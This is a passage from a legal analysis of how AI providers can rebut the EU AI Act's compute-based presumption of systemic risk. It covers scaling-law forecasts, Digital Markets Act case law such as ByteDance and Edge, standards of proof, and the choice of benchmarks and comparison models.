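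Much of this information could hurt the provider's case. A company that describes its model as narrow may have to disclose that a fifth of its training data is computer code. It is still better off disclosing this, because the Commission can reopen an acceptance based on substantially incomplete information.

### Arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities

The more promising argument is that the model does not match the most advanced models. The wording of Article 52(2) does not fit this argument well, because it assumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission nevertheless accepts the argument, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to those capabilities. It has good reason to do so, since a presumption that a provider could never rebut would make the compute threshold the legal test.

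The Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. It considers how much compute was used to train the model, how far this exceeds the threshold, and anything else that bears on capability, including benchmark scores. To succeed, the provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This test is demanding, so the Commission would probably win close cases.

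The guidelines do not specify which models are the most advanced, which benchmarks to use or how far behind a model has to be, so the provider has to propose the comparison itself. A credible comparison would cover the newest models from several leading developers, on benchmarks those developers use for their own models. The number of models included matters a great deal, because a model in fifteenth place is plainly behind the best three but may not be behind "the most advanced models" if that group has twenty members.

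Filing early can also weaken a provider's argument. Suppose a provider files in January for a model that it will finish in June. The Commission would compare the model's expected June capabilities with those of the leading models in January. If the leading models improve in the meantime, the filing understates how far behind the provider's model will be on release. The provider can send an updated comparison later, but the guidelines do not oblige the Commission to use it.

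The Act does not settle whether a specialised model belongs in the class if it matches the most advanced models in only one capability. A model might, for example, translate better than any other and be mediocre at everything else. The sensible reading is that one strong score is not enough, because otherwise a developer could enter the class by excelling at something harmless. That reasoning would not help a model whose one strength was breaking into computer systems. The Commission should give most weight to capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and a provider should expect questions about those first.

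### Forecasting a benchmark score from smaller training runs

A provider that files before training has no model to test, so it can only forecast. The guidelines mention "scaling analyses" as one way to do this but set no standard for them. These analyses rely on the observation that a model's prediction error falls in a fairly regular way as developers use more compute.

The developer starts by training several small models with the same recipe as the planned one, each with about ten times as much compute as the one before. It measures each model's loss, which is the average error in predicting text that the model has not seen. Then it fits a curve through the results, commonly of this form:

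loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α are constants that the developer fits to its measurements. Extending the curve to the planned compute gives the expected loss of the full model.

The developer needs another curve to convert loss into a benchmark score, because loss is not itself a capability. This curve is usually S-shaped. Scores are little better than chance for small models, climb steeply over a fairly narrow range of loss, and then level off.

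That conversion is the weakest part of the forecast. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions with four possible answers each, so guessing alone scores 25%. A developer has run three small models and tries two S-shaped curves. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Training compute | Measured score | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 26% | 26% | 27% |
| 10^23 | 30% | 29% | 31% |
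| 10^24 | 39% | 40% | 39% |
| 2.3 × 10^25 (planned) | – | 68% | 54% |

With 500 questions, chance moves a score by about two percentage points, so both curves fit the measurements equally well. But their predictions for the planned model differ by 14 points. If the leading models score 70%, Curve A puts the new model almost level with them, while Curve B puts it well behind. A provider that wants to avoid classification therefore has a reason to submit Curve B.

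A curve that accurately predicts the pre-trained model's capabilities may still greatly underestimate those of the finished product. After pre-training, developers add instruction training, reinforcement learning and tools, all of which can raise scores without much effect on the measured loss. The small models in the analysis have often had none of these.

The Commission also can't check a forecast by testing a model that doesn't exist yet. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other organisations complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. Until the EU has that capacity, the Commission has good reason to distrust forecasts.

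A provider can make its forecast more convincing by submitting the results of every small run, including those that don't fit the curve. It can also fit the curve without its largest completed run and show how well the curve predicts that run. It can give a range instead of a single figure and commit to sending results from checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). A large gap between the forecast and the leading models' scores helps most. If the forecast range is 54% to 68% and the leading models score 95%, the choice of curve hardly affects the conclusion.

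### Arguing that a capable model presents no systemic risk

A provider may instead concede that its model is among the most capable but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The European Commission acknowledges in its general FAQ that a model might present no such risks "for other reasons", but gives no example. The guidelines rule out the argument that a provider's mitigations make the model safe, which is the one most providers would want to use.

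The main justification for this rule is that if good safeguards took a model out of the class, its provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them. If the provider then let them decay, the Commission would have to classify the model again. The European Commission says that safeguards may bring a systemic risk down to an acceptable level, but the model still presents that risk. A provider can therefore contest a model's classification only if the model would present no systemic risk even without safety or security measures.

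The words "due to its specific characteristics" support this view for some safeguards. A filter that a provider runs on its own servers to block dangerous requests is a feature of the service, and anyone who obtains the model's parameters gets the model without it.

Refusal training is harder to exclude on the wording alone, because it changes the model's parameters, and few things are more specific to a model than its parameters. A provider could also argue that Article 3(65) refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, and that effects its safeguards reliably prevent are not reasonably foreseeable. On this view, the Commission assumes the point in dispute when it writes that a model with mitigations still poses systemic risks.

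The Commission would probably win that argument. Article 55 requires mitigation from providers because their model is in the class, and it would be odd if doing it well released them from the duty. Users have also repeatedly found ways around refusal training, and a modest amount of further training can often remove it. But the Commission's published answer on whether safeguards count begins with "Generally, no", which leaves some room for exceptions.

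The best candidate for an exception is a model that never learned the dangerous material, for example because its developer removed virology papers from the training data. The guidelines list data curation among the facts that bear on capability, and such a model has no safeguard to switch off. The provider should therefore present the filtering as evidence that the model lacks the capability, not as a mitigation, even if the filtering was done for safety. It should support this with tests in which evaluators try hard to draw the knowledge out, and should also test whether a little extra training restores what the filtering left out.

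Even then, the provider has dealt with only one risk, and to leave the class on this ground it must show that the model presents no systemic risk of any kind. If the model knew no virology but could carry out serious cyberattacks, the provider's argument would fail. Arguing that no other company can build on the model would cover every risk, but a general-purpose model is by definition one that developers can integrate into a variety of products. A model that is technically impossible to integrate may therefore not be general-purpose, and if the provider merely refuses to allow integration, the Commission could call the refusal a mitigation.

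Few models are likely to avoid classification this way. A provider with any evidence of a capability gap should present it first and argue the absence of systemic risk only as a fallback.

### What acceptance and rejection bring

Article 52 sets no deadline for the European Commission's decision. The Commission commits to giving reasons for accepting or rejecting the arguments, and to sending the provider a draft decision letter before rejecting them. Filing arguments does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

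The Act describes only rejection, so the effects of acceptance come from the guidelines and the decision itself. The provider's extra duties for the model end when the Commission informs it that the arguments are accepted. Acceptance is not retroactive, so if the model had already crossed the threshold, the duties applied from the crossing until the provider received the decision. A provider whose arguments are accepted before the crossing would presumably never have these duties, which is one more reason to file early.

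After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if a fact on which the decision rested changes substantially, if it learns that such a change is coming, or if it discovers that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then change the acceptance to a rejection. The guidelines set no time limit for this renewed notification, so a provider should check whether the decision sets one. An acceptance protects the provider only from classification through the compute presumption, because the Commission can still designate the model under Annex XIII.

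This condition matters because the Commission treats all of a provider's later versions from the same pre-training run as one model. A provider that gains acceptance for a modest first version may lose it by giving a later version better reasoning and a web browser.

A rejection confirms the model is in the class, usually from the day its compute passed 10^25 operations. The provider's duties between that day and the model's release are less clear. Orrick points out that the guidelines offer no significant explanation of how the duties apply during development, although the Commission had said the AI Office would clarify this.

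The Act gives a provider no right to a reassessment after a rejection, because Article 52(5) covers only designations under Annex XIII. The European Commission has partly filled this gap, since it may take account of uncertainties in the evidence and set conditions in its decision for reassessing the model. A provider whose case depends on forecasts should ask for such conditions in its filing, for example a new assessment once it has test results for the finished model.

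### An invented case: a translation model

Suppose a company in Copenhagen plans a model that translates and transcribes 120 languages. It will also summarise documents and answer questions about them, so the company accepts that the model is probably general-purpose. The model will have 110 billion parameters and train on 32 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Non-public synthetic data and fine-tuning add 0.2 × 10^25, for a total of 2.3 × 10^25.

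On 11 January 2027 the board approves a contract for the computing time. The company now knows that the model will cross the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 25 January. It files on 22 January. The notification gives the figure of 2.3 × 10^25 and the calculation behind it. In its rebuttal, the company argues that the model will lack high-impact capabilities. Based on five smaller runs, it forecasts that the model will score 20% to 35% on a programming benchmark on which the leading models score 85%, with similar gaps in mathematics and biology. It admits that it expects the model to lead in translation.

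In February the AI Office replies with questions. It would probably want to know:

- what the 32 trillion tokens contain, since there are nowhere near enough translated texts in the world to fill them, and how much of the rest is computer code or scientific writing;
- whether the small models had the same fine-tuning and tools that the finished model will have;
- how many small runs the company carried out in total, and why it used these five;
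- how the forecasts change if testers use better prompts and allow many attempts;
- whether the company plans to turn the same pre-trained model into a general assistant;
- whether it will publish the parameters, so that others could train the model further.

The question about training data is the most dangerous for the company. A model trained on most of the public web to learn languages has also been trained on a great deal of programming and chemistry, so its narrow purpose does not prove that its capabilities are narrow.

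Training starts on 1 March. On 27 March the training compute passes 10^25 operations, and the model is presumed to belong to the class. The main run ends on 1 May. On 10 May the company sends the Commission its first results for the nearly finished model, which scores 31% on the programming benchmark, or 38% with a code interpreter and repeated attempts. The forecast was slightly too low, but the gap to the leading models is still 47 points.

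Suppose the Commission accepts the arguments and informs the company on 14 June. The company's extra duties end that day, after eleven weeks. In October the company decides to train the model further on programming and connect it to a code interpreter for customers. Both changes affect facts the Commission relied on when it accepted the arguments, so the company has to notify the Commission again once it knows it will make them. If the new version scores 75%, the Commission may well reverse its decision.

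Suppose the Commission instead rejects the arguments on 14 June, perhaps because the company never gave a clear account of its training data. The model stays in the class, and the company's duties date from 27 March. If it did nothing to meet them while it waited, it would have been in breach for eleven weeks. The company can challenge the decision in court, or ask for a new assessment if the decision sets conditions for one.

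On these figures, the company deserves to win. The gap is wide and stayed wide after a serious attempt to raise the score, and the forecast was roughly right. The same filing would probably fail if the gap were ten points.

### Common mistakes

Most errors in a filing leave traces that the AI Office can find by comparing documents, often without testing the model.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
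| Waiting for final test results before notifying | The contract for computing time is months older than the notification |
| Counting only the pre-training run | The reported compute equals 6 × parameters × tokens exactly, with nothing for fine-tuning or synthetic data |
| Discounting low-precision operations | The figure is a half or a quarter of what the hardware records imply |
| Comparing the model with last year's leaders | The newest models are missing from the comparison |
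| Choosing only benchmarks on which the model is weak | The company's launch announcement boasts of scores that the filing left out |
| Testing without tools that customers will have | The test settings do not match the "expected tool use" in the same filing |
| Giving a forecast as a single number | The AI Office cannot redraw the curve, because the small runs and error range are missing |
| Relying on safeguards | The low-risk results disappear when testers switch off the filters or use a version without refusal training |
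| Treating the filing as a suspension of duties | The company has no risk assessment or incident records for the weeks before the decision |
| Treating acceptance as permanent | A later version has new tools or much higher scores, and the Commission has received no new notification |

The contradiction with the launch announcement may be the hardest to avoid, because different people in a company write the two documents. The lawyers need to argue that the model is well behind the leaders, while the sales staff want customers to believe it has caught up, so someone should read both documents before either goes out.

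## Who must prove what, and how convincingly

When a filing leaves the Commission unsure whether a model belongs in the class, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof and how strong the evidence has to be. The AI Act assigns the burden only in outline and sets no clear standard of proof. The Commission has filled both gaps with wording from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law that imposes special duties on the largest online platforms. Companies have contested their designations under that law since 2023, and the resulting judgments are the best guide to how an EU court would treat an AI provider's rebuttal.

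### The burden on each route

The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. A provider that notifies the European Commission establishes for itself that its model exceeds this threshold. Under paragraph 34 of the guidelines, the provider then has to produce the evidence that the presumption is wrong for its model. When the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, it cannot rely on a presumption about capabilities and must itself make the case for designation.

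| Disputed point | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|
| Training compute exceeded 10^25 operations | The Commission, unless the provider has notified |
| A model above the threshold lacks high-impact capabilities | The provider |
| A highly capable model presents no systemic risk | The provider |
| A model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities (Annex XIII) | The Commission |
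| At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model | The Commission |
| A model with that many business users still has no high impact on the internal market | Probably the provider |
| An accepted rebuttal rested on misleading information, or the facts have changed since | Probably the Commission, because it wants to undo its own decision |

A company can therefore win by challenging the fact behind a presumption. Meta, the owner of Facebook, did this with Marketplace, its classified ads service. In June 2026 the General Court annulled Meta's designation for Marketplace but upheld it for Messenger, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA* explains that the Commission had not sufficiently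 established that Marketplace was an important gateway in its own right, partly because the Commission's method of identifying business users no longer worked after the platform changed in 2023. For Messenger, the court accepted the Commission's counting method.

Apple was less successful a month later when it contested its designation for the App Store. The General Court agreed with the Commission that the store's versions for different Apple devices form one service because they all connect app developers with users, as Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports. An AI provider that tried to divide its training compute between two versions of the same model would probably face similar reasoning.

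The presumption about business users in Annex XIII is narrower than the compute presumption because it concerns only market impact, one of seven criteria, and proves nothing about capability. It is also easier to trigger than the DMA's equivalent, which requires 10,000 business users who were active during the year, plus 45 million monthly end users. Annex XIII counts registered business users, including firms that opened an account and never used it again. The Act does not explain how a provider could rebut this presumption. A provider with 12,000 business accounts might show that only 900 of them sent the model a request in the past year, and a careful Commission would address that evidence rather than rely on the total.

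The burden of proof alone can decide a case. Suppose two models get identical test results, which leave a 40% chance that each matches the most advanced models. The first took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train and the second took 0.9 × 10^25. The first stays in the class because its provider can't show that it doesn't match the most advanced models, and the second stays out because the Commission can't show that it does.

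### The wording taken from the Digital Markets Act

The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach consumers. Its Article 3(5) lets a company that meets the thresholds argue against designation, and Article 52(2) of the AI Act follows it closely. The DMA also regulates what the Commission does with those arguments, and here the two laws differ.

| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52 |
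|---|---|---|
| What the company may file | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" | The same |
| How often it should succeed | "Exceptionally" | The same |
| Grounds | The circumstances in which the service operates | The model's specific characteristics |
| Test for the arguments | Whether they "manifestly call into question" the presumption | None beyond the words above |
| What a strong filing leads to | A market investigation, in which the Commission examines the service in depth | Acceptance |
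| Deadline for the Commission | 45 working days | None |

The European Commission nevertheless applies the "manifestly" test to AI models in paragraph 37 of its guidelines. It also copied the rule on the burden of proof almost word for word from recital 23 of the DMA, including the plural "quantitative thresholds", although Article 51 of the AI Act sets only one.

### ByteDance v Commission

The leading ruling on this test is the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2024), in a case brought by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. When ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023, it argued that it should not be a gatekeeper. On 5 September the Commission rejected its arguments without a market investigation and designated it a gatekeeper. ByteDance sued, failed to have the designation suspended during the case, and lost on 17 July 2024.

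A gatekeeper has to meet three requirements, and the DMA presumes each of them from figures.

| Requirement | Presumed if | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion; service offered in at least three member states | Turnover too low, but market value above the threshold; available in every member state |
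| Important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users | 125 million end users in 2022 and more than 10,000 business users |
| Entrenched and durable position | User thresholds met in each of three years | Met in 2020, 2021 and 2022 |

In court, ByteDance accepted that it met the thresholds but argued that the Commission had held its rebuttal to too high a standard. It said that doubts or prima facie evidence (evidence that would be enough if unanswered) should have led to a market investigation. The court disagreed, inferring from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" that the standard is high. It held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that its arguments call the presumptions into question.

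The court also limited how much proof the Commission could demand. The Commission had written at one point that it needed "convincing" evidence. The court said this would have been too much to ask if it meant evidence that conclusively disproved the presumption, but found that the Commission had not meant that.

The invented translation model from the previous section shows how much these standards differ. It scored 38% on a programming benchmark on which the leaders scored 85%. If the company only had to raise doubts, this result alone might be enough. Under the court's test, the company would also want to show similar gaps in other important subjects and answer the obvious objections, such as that its testers prompted the model poorly. If it had to disprove the presumption conclusively, it would have to show that no tester could ever get better performance from the model, which is impossible.

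The ruling helps companies on the kind of evidence they can submit. The Commission may not dismiss an argument that relates directly to a presumption merely because it isn't expressed in figures. The DMA expressly excludes only economic arguments about market definition or efficiencies. By the same logic, an AI provider could submit experts' reviews of its model's work alongside benchmark scores.

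ByteDance's factual arguments were less successful. It pointed out that most of its market value came from China. The court replied that ByteDance could use that value, wherever it came from, to strengthen its position in the EU. ByteDance had to prove any cultural or regulatory barriers that prevented this, and TikTok's rapid growth in Europe suggested there were none. Similarly, an AI provider that says its compute went into something unusual, such as rare languages, would have to show that the compute had not also produced general capabilities.

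ByteDance also argued that TikTok was not an important gateway because ByteDance lacked an ecosystem, a family of connected services such as Meta's. The court accepted that an ecosystem can be relevant but held that a single service can be a gateway without one. The fact that many TikTok users also used other social networks did not help ByteDance either. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, the court considered this common and expected it of TikTok in particular, because Facebook and Instagram already had so many users when TikTok arrived. The court also rejected ByteDance's arguments that advertisers made little use of TikTok and that it was smaller than Facebook and Instagram. The Commission had noted that TikTok was already half their size.

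The court found two errors by the Commission but excused both. First, the Commission had wrongly dismissed ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant. The court held that this error could not have changed the result, because low turnover could not rebut the presumption by itself and none of the arguments that might have supported it had succeeded. Second, the Commission had failed to tell ByteDance in advance that it thought the company had an ecosystem, but the court found the other reasons in the decision sufficient.

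An AI provider that wants to overturn a rejection should therefore challenge every reason that could support it. In the ruling on turnover, the court also accepted that a fact too weak to rebut a presumption alone might do so together with others, so moderate gaps on several benchmarks could succeed where a gap on one would fail.

### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, where 15 judges heard the case on 12 May 2026. Crofts (2026) reports in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status* that the company told the judges it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not prove it wrong. ByteDance read Article 3(5) as containing a stricter test, with the word "exceptionally", for a company that wants to escape designation altogether, and an easier test for one that only wants a market investigation. The Commission replied that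 there is one test.

A Wolters Kluwer post on the hearing calls part of ByteDance's argument reasonable, since a company that gets only one chance to file can't foresee how much evidence the Commission will want. But it also says that choosing between one test and two would probably make little difference, because "manifestly" is demanding enough by itself.

The parties also disagreed about what the presumptions are for. *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026) reports that ByteDance's lawyer said 70% to 80% of TikTok users also use several other platforms, so businesses could reach them elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer answered that some groups of users may still depend on TikTok. According to Courthouse News, ByteDance complained that a law meant for entrenched companies was catching fast-growing challengers, and the Commission answered that it had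 to act early because of such growth.

On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the Court, in a non-binding opinion, to dismiss the appeal. As Schrepel (2026) reports in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, Biondi keeps the "high degree of plausibility" standard and restates it as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". He calls the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" unfortunate.

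Under the DMA, the Commission "may" open a market investigation when a company's arguments are strong enough. The Commission told the Court that this left it a choice, but Biondi thinks it can't reject such arguments without investigating. He would also require companies to submit all rebuttal material with the notification, whereas the Commission's published practice under the AI Act allows new information later.

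The Court asked Biondi to address only some of the issues, so the opinion does not cover all of ByteDance's case. The Court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. It often follows its Advocates General, so a provider that files before the judgment should assume that the standard will survive.

### Whether the test carries over to AI models

The best argument that the Digital Markets Act's (DMA) high standard for rebuttals also applies under the AI Act is the wording. Article 52(2) of the AI Act repeats the DMA's phrases about "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and exceptional cases, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted both laws within two years. If they had wanted to make rebuttals easier for AI providers, they would probably not have kept the word "exceptionally". The practical position is also similar, because in both cases the company holds most of the evidence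 and a high standard gives it a reason to disclose that evidence.

The best argument against applying the "high degree of plausibility" standard to AI providers is that the AI Act omits the word "manifestly". Its legislators had the DMA in front of them and left that part out. The General Court relied on "exceptionally" and "manifestly" together. If the Court of Justice shares Biondi's reservations about "exceptionally", the standard will depend more on "manifestly", and AI providers could argue that their law doesn't contain that word. The standard also has little precedent. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments for "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance ruling.

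The two thresholds also differ in how strongly they support their presumptions. A service with 125 million users is very likely to be an important route to customers, because a service becomes one mainly by having many users. Training compute is weaker evidence that a model matches the best ones, and it gets weaker every year as those models improve. A court might therefore reasonably require less evidence to rebut the compute presumption.

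The differences in procedure could help either side. Under the DMA, the Commission uses the "manifestly" test to decide within 45 working days which companies warrant further investigation. The AI Act provides for neither the deadline nor the investigation. A provider can argue that a quick filter does not belong in a procedure without a deadline. The Commission can answer that a company seeking final acceptance should have to prove more than one seeking only an investigation.

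A provider that persuades a court to discard the test in paragraph 37 of the guidelines might then face a stricter one. The text of Article 52(2) would still require arguments that "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, and demonstrating that a model is outside the class may well be harder than calling a presumption into question, even manifestly. It is safer to argue first that the evidence meets the guidelines' test, and only in the alternative that the test is too strict. The Commission has announced that test and will find it hard to abandon in a single case.

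An EU court would probably uphold a demanding standard of proof for AI providers, whether or not it kept the word "manifestly". The argument most likely to soften that standard is that compute is a weak proxy for a model's capabilities.

### Rebuttals that succeeded

Seven of the services that companies notified in the DMA's first round, in 2023, met the thresholds but avoided designation. In September 2023, the Commission accepted the arguments against designating Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser without a market investigation. It investigated Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services (the Edge browser, the Bing search engine and Microsoft's advertising service) and decided in February 2024 not to designate any of them. As Wolters Kluwer points out, every rebuttal that reached a market investigation succeeded, which explains why ByteDance tried so hard to get an investigation.

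The reasons are clearest for Edge, because a competitor challenged the decision. Opera, a Norwegian browser maker, argued that Edge has a privileged position on Windows, where people have to use it to download any other browser. The General Court dismissed the case on 2 September 2026. It said Microsoft had met the thresholds but shown that Edge "did not constitute an important gateway", as quoted in Thurrott's *EU General Court Confirms That Microsoft Edge is Not a Gatekeeper*. According to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026), the court cited a browser usage figure of 5.8%, presumably Edge's share.

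The other explanations in this table are inferences from how the services work.

| Service | How it escaped | What probably made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail and Outlook.com | Accepted on the filing | A business can email their users from any other provider |
| Samsung's browser | Accepted on the filing | Many people have it on their phones, but it is small beside Chrome and Safari |
| iMessage | After investigation | People use it mainly for private messages, not to deal with businesses |
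| Edge | After investigation | Low usage compared with rival browsers |
| Bing and Microsoft's advertising service | After investigation | Both are small beside Google's services |

Most of these services were large in absolute terms but small compared with their rivals. Recital 23 of the DMA allows this comparison by letting the Commission consider a service's importance within the overall scale of that kind of service. TikTok had nearly three times the required number of end users and had grown quickly and, unlike most of these services, it was already half the size of the market leaders.

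Edge is the most useful precedent for an AI provider. Because it came preinstalled with Windows, it could pass a threshold for user numbers without being among the leading browsers, much as a model can pass 10^25 operations without being among the leading models. In both cases the company should use figures to show how far its product is behind the leaders. However, the court held only that the Commission was entitled to accept Microsoft's arguments, not that it would have been wrong to reject them.

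Another approach is to argue that the metric doesn't show what the law is concerned with, which is probably why the email services succeeded despite their high user numbers. The closest AI equivalent would be a model whose compute added little capability, for example because a long training run on poor data stopped improving it halfway through. Its provider should submit the training measurements that show where the improvement stopped.

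The AI Act does not provide for market investigations, but the AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it. A provider confident of its results could invite such an evaluation in its filing. The Commission doesn't have to agree, but the invitation would make it harder to reject the filing on the ground that the provider ran all the tests itself.

### Deriving a standard from the cost of errors

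The judgments infer the standard from the words of a statute. Another way to choose one is to ask which mistakes cost more. The Commission can designate a model that doesn't qualify, at a cost of C1, or fail to designate one that does, at a cost of C2. Let p be the probability that the model qualifies, given all the evidence. Then:

expected cost of designating = (1 − p) × C1

expected cost of not designating = p × C2

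Designation is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2, which is the case when:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the usual "more likely than not" standard in civil disputes. If a missed designation is nine times as bad as a wrong one (C1 = 1, C2 = 9), the threshold falls to 10%. A provider would then have to show a probability of at least 90% that its model doesn't qualify, which is one way to read "a high degree of plausibility". Criminal law sets a higher threshold. The maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to punish one innocent person implies a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%, for conviction.

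C1 covers the unnecessary evaluation, reporting and security work that a wrongly designated provider does, and any useful products it delays or abandons. C2 is the harm that the extra duties would have prevented. Using the full cost of a disaster would exaggerate C2, because a model outside the class may never cause one and a model inside it still might. Suppose the duties cost €10 million and have a 0.9% chance of preventing an incident that would cost €10 billion. C2 is then €90 million and the threshold is 10%.

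Either mistake does less harm if it can be corrected. A provider designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, which limits C1. If the Commission wrongly accepts a rebuttal, it can still designate the model later, but this limits C2 only if it notices the mistake before any harm occurs. Designation may then come too late for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the provider can't recall the copies. The Commission therefore has good reason to require stronger evidence from providers that plan an open release.

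The formula also shows why the quality of the compute threshold matters. Suppose a provider's test results are eight times as likely to come from a model that falls short of the leaders as from one that matches them, and that 80% of models above 10^25 operations match them. The odds that this model matches the leaders were 4 to 1 before the tests and are 1 to 2 afterwards, a probability of 33%. With a probability threshold of 10%, the Commission should reject the rebuttal. If only 40% of models above the compute threshold match the leaders, the same results bring the probability down to about 8%, and the Commission should accept. These figures are invented, but the direction isn't in doubt. As the fixed compute threshold ages, the Commission should accept rebuttals on weaker evidence than it once required.

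### Objections to reasoning from costs

Nobody knows the costs well enough to rely on the result. In the example above, the 0.9% chance of preventing an incident was a guess. If the true figure is a tenth of that, C2 is €9 million and the threshold rises from 10% to 53%. A court could not determine from the available evidence which figure is right, so an official who wanted a particular outcome could choose the guess that produced it.

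A low threshold also means many wrong designations. If 100 models each have a 15% chance of qualifying, a regulator with a 10% threshold designates all of them, about 85 wrongly. The companies behind those 85 models then have duties that legislators meant for others, and each can fairly object that its model probably doesn't belong in the class. This is acceptable under the formula because it may still minimise the total harm from errors, but courts tend to think that individual companies have rights that such a calculation can't override.

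The legislators may already have weighed missed models against unnecessary paperwork. They chose a presumption, put the burden of proof on the provider and allowed exemptions only in exceptional cases, presumably because they feared missed models more. If the Commission also raises the standard of proof for that reason, it counts the harm of a missed model twice.

p also mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about law. Both sides may agree on what a model can do and still disagree about how many models count as "the most advanced", which more testing can't settle. If the Commission treats that ambiguity as a 50% chance that the model qualifies, the provider loses because the law is vaguely drafted. A court should first decide what the words mean, then apply the standard of proof only to uncertainty about the facts, including statistical uncertainty in the scores.

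Comparing the harm from each kind of error is therefore a poor way to decide individual cases, but it is more useful for testing a general rule. Someone who defends the "manifestly" standard should be prepared to say that missing a model is several times worse than wrongly including one, and someone who thinks doubts should be enough has to explain why missing a model is not that much worse.

### The precautionary principle

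EU law has a similar rule in the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental and health law. Authorities may act against a serious risk before science has fully established it, but they need some scientific basis. In 2002 the General Court rejected Pfizer's challenge to an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, but added that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. Authorities should also keep precautionary measures proportionate and review them as knowledge improves.

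Article 52 doesn't mention the precautionary principle, and the principle adds little when a provider rebuts a designation, because the burden of proof is already on the provider. It matters more for designations under Annex XIII, where the Commission has to make the case. If tests showed that a model gives unusual help with dangerous biology but experts disagreed about how often this would lead to an attack, the Commission could use the principle to designate the model without waiting for them to agree. The principle would help the Commission much less with the protein model ESM3, where the case for designation rests partly on judgements of risk that no experiment has confirmed.

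The principle also doesn't excuse the Commission from proving facts it can check. The number of business users is in the provider's records, and the AI Office can measure many capabilities by testing the model. If two weeks of testing would settle whether a model can do something dangerous, the Commission should run the tests before it relies on precaution.

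## What an evaluation result can prove

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A test result is narrower, for example that a model answered 124 of 200 questions correctly. To base a legal finding on that result, a party has to choose comparison models and tests, rule out chance, and show that the tests measure a legally relevant capability. The other side can win by refuting any one of these steps.

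No EU rule prescribes how to evaluate a model's capabilities. The most specific proposal is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an outside study for the Joint Research Centre that does not bind the Commission. NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on draft guidance in early 2026. According to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is voluntary and covers choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and should carry more weight in Brussels, because the EU belongs to the network along with nine countries.

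### Choosing the comparison models

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator choose a single reference model and treat any model that scores at least as high as having high-impact capabilities. Their example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and which almost any serious new model would now beat. They recommend that the regulator update the thresholds every six months.

Whether a model matches "the most advanced models" can depend on how that phrase is defined. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 for anyone to download. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. GLM-5.2 therefore matches the most advanced models if the phrase includes every model that led the field in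 the past year, but falls short if it means only the best ones available on the day.

A party can challenge its opponent's choice of comparison models by repeating the analysis with another defensible set. If the conclusion reverses, it depended more on the choice of models than on the data. The provider should also expect the Commission to compare its model with the weakest member of the leading group rather than the strongest. On one of CAISI's programming tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 61% and its Mythos Preview scored 80%. If both count as most advanced, a model can score 19 percentage points below the leader and still qualify.

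### Choosing the tests

The choice of test can matter even more. These are some of CAISI's results, in per cent, with standard errors (a measure of random error).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (30 school competition problems in mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |
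| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |

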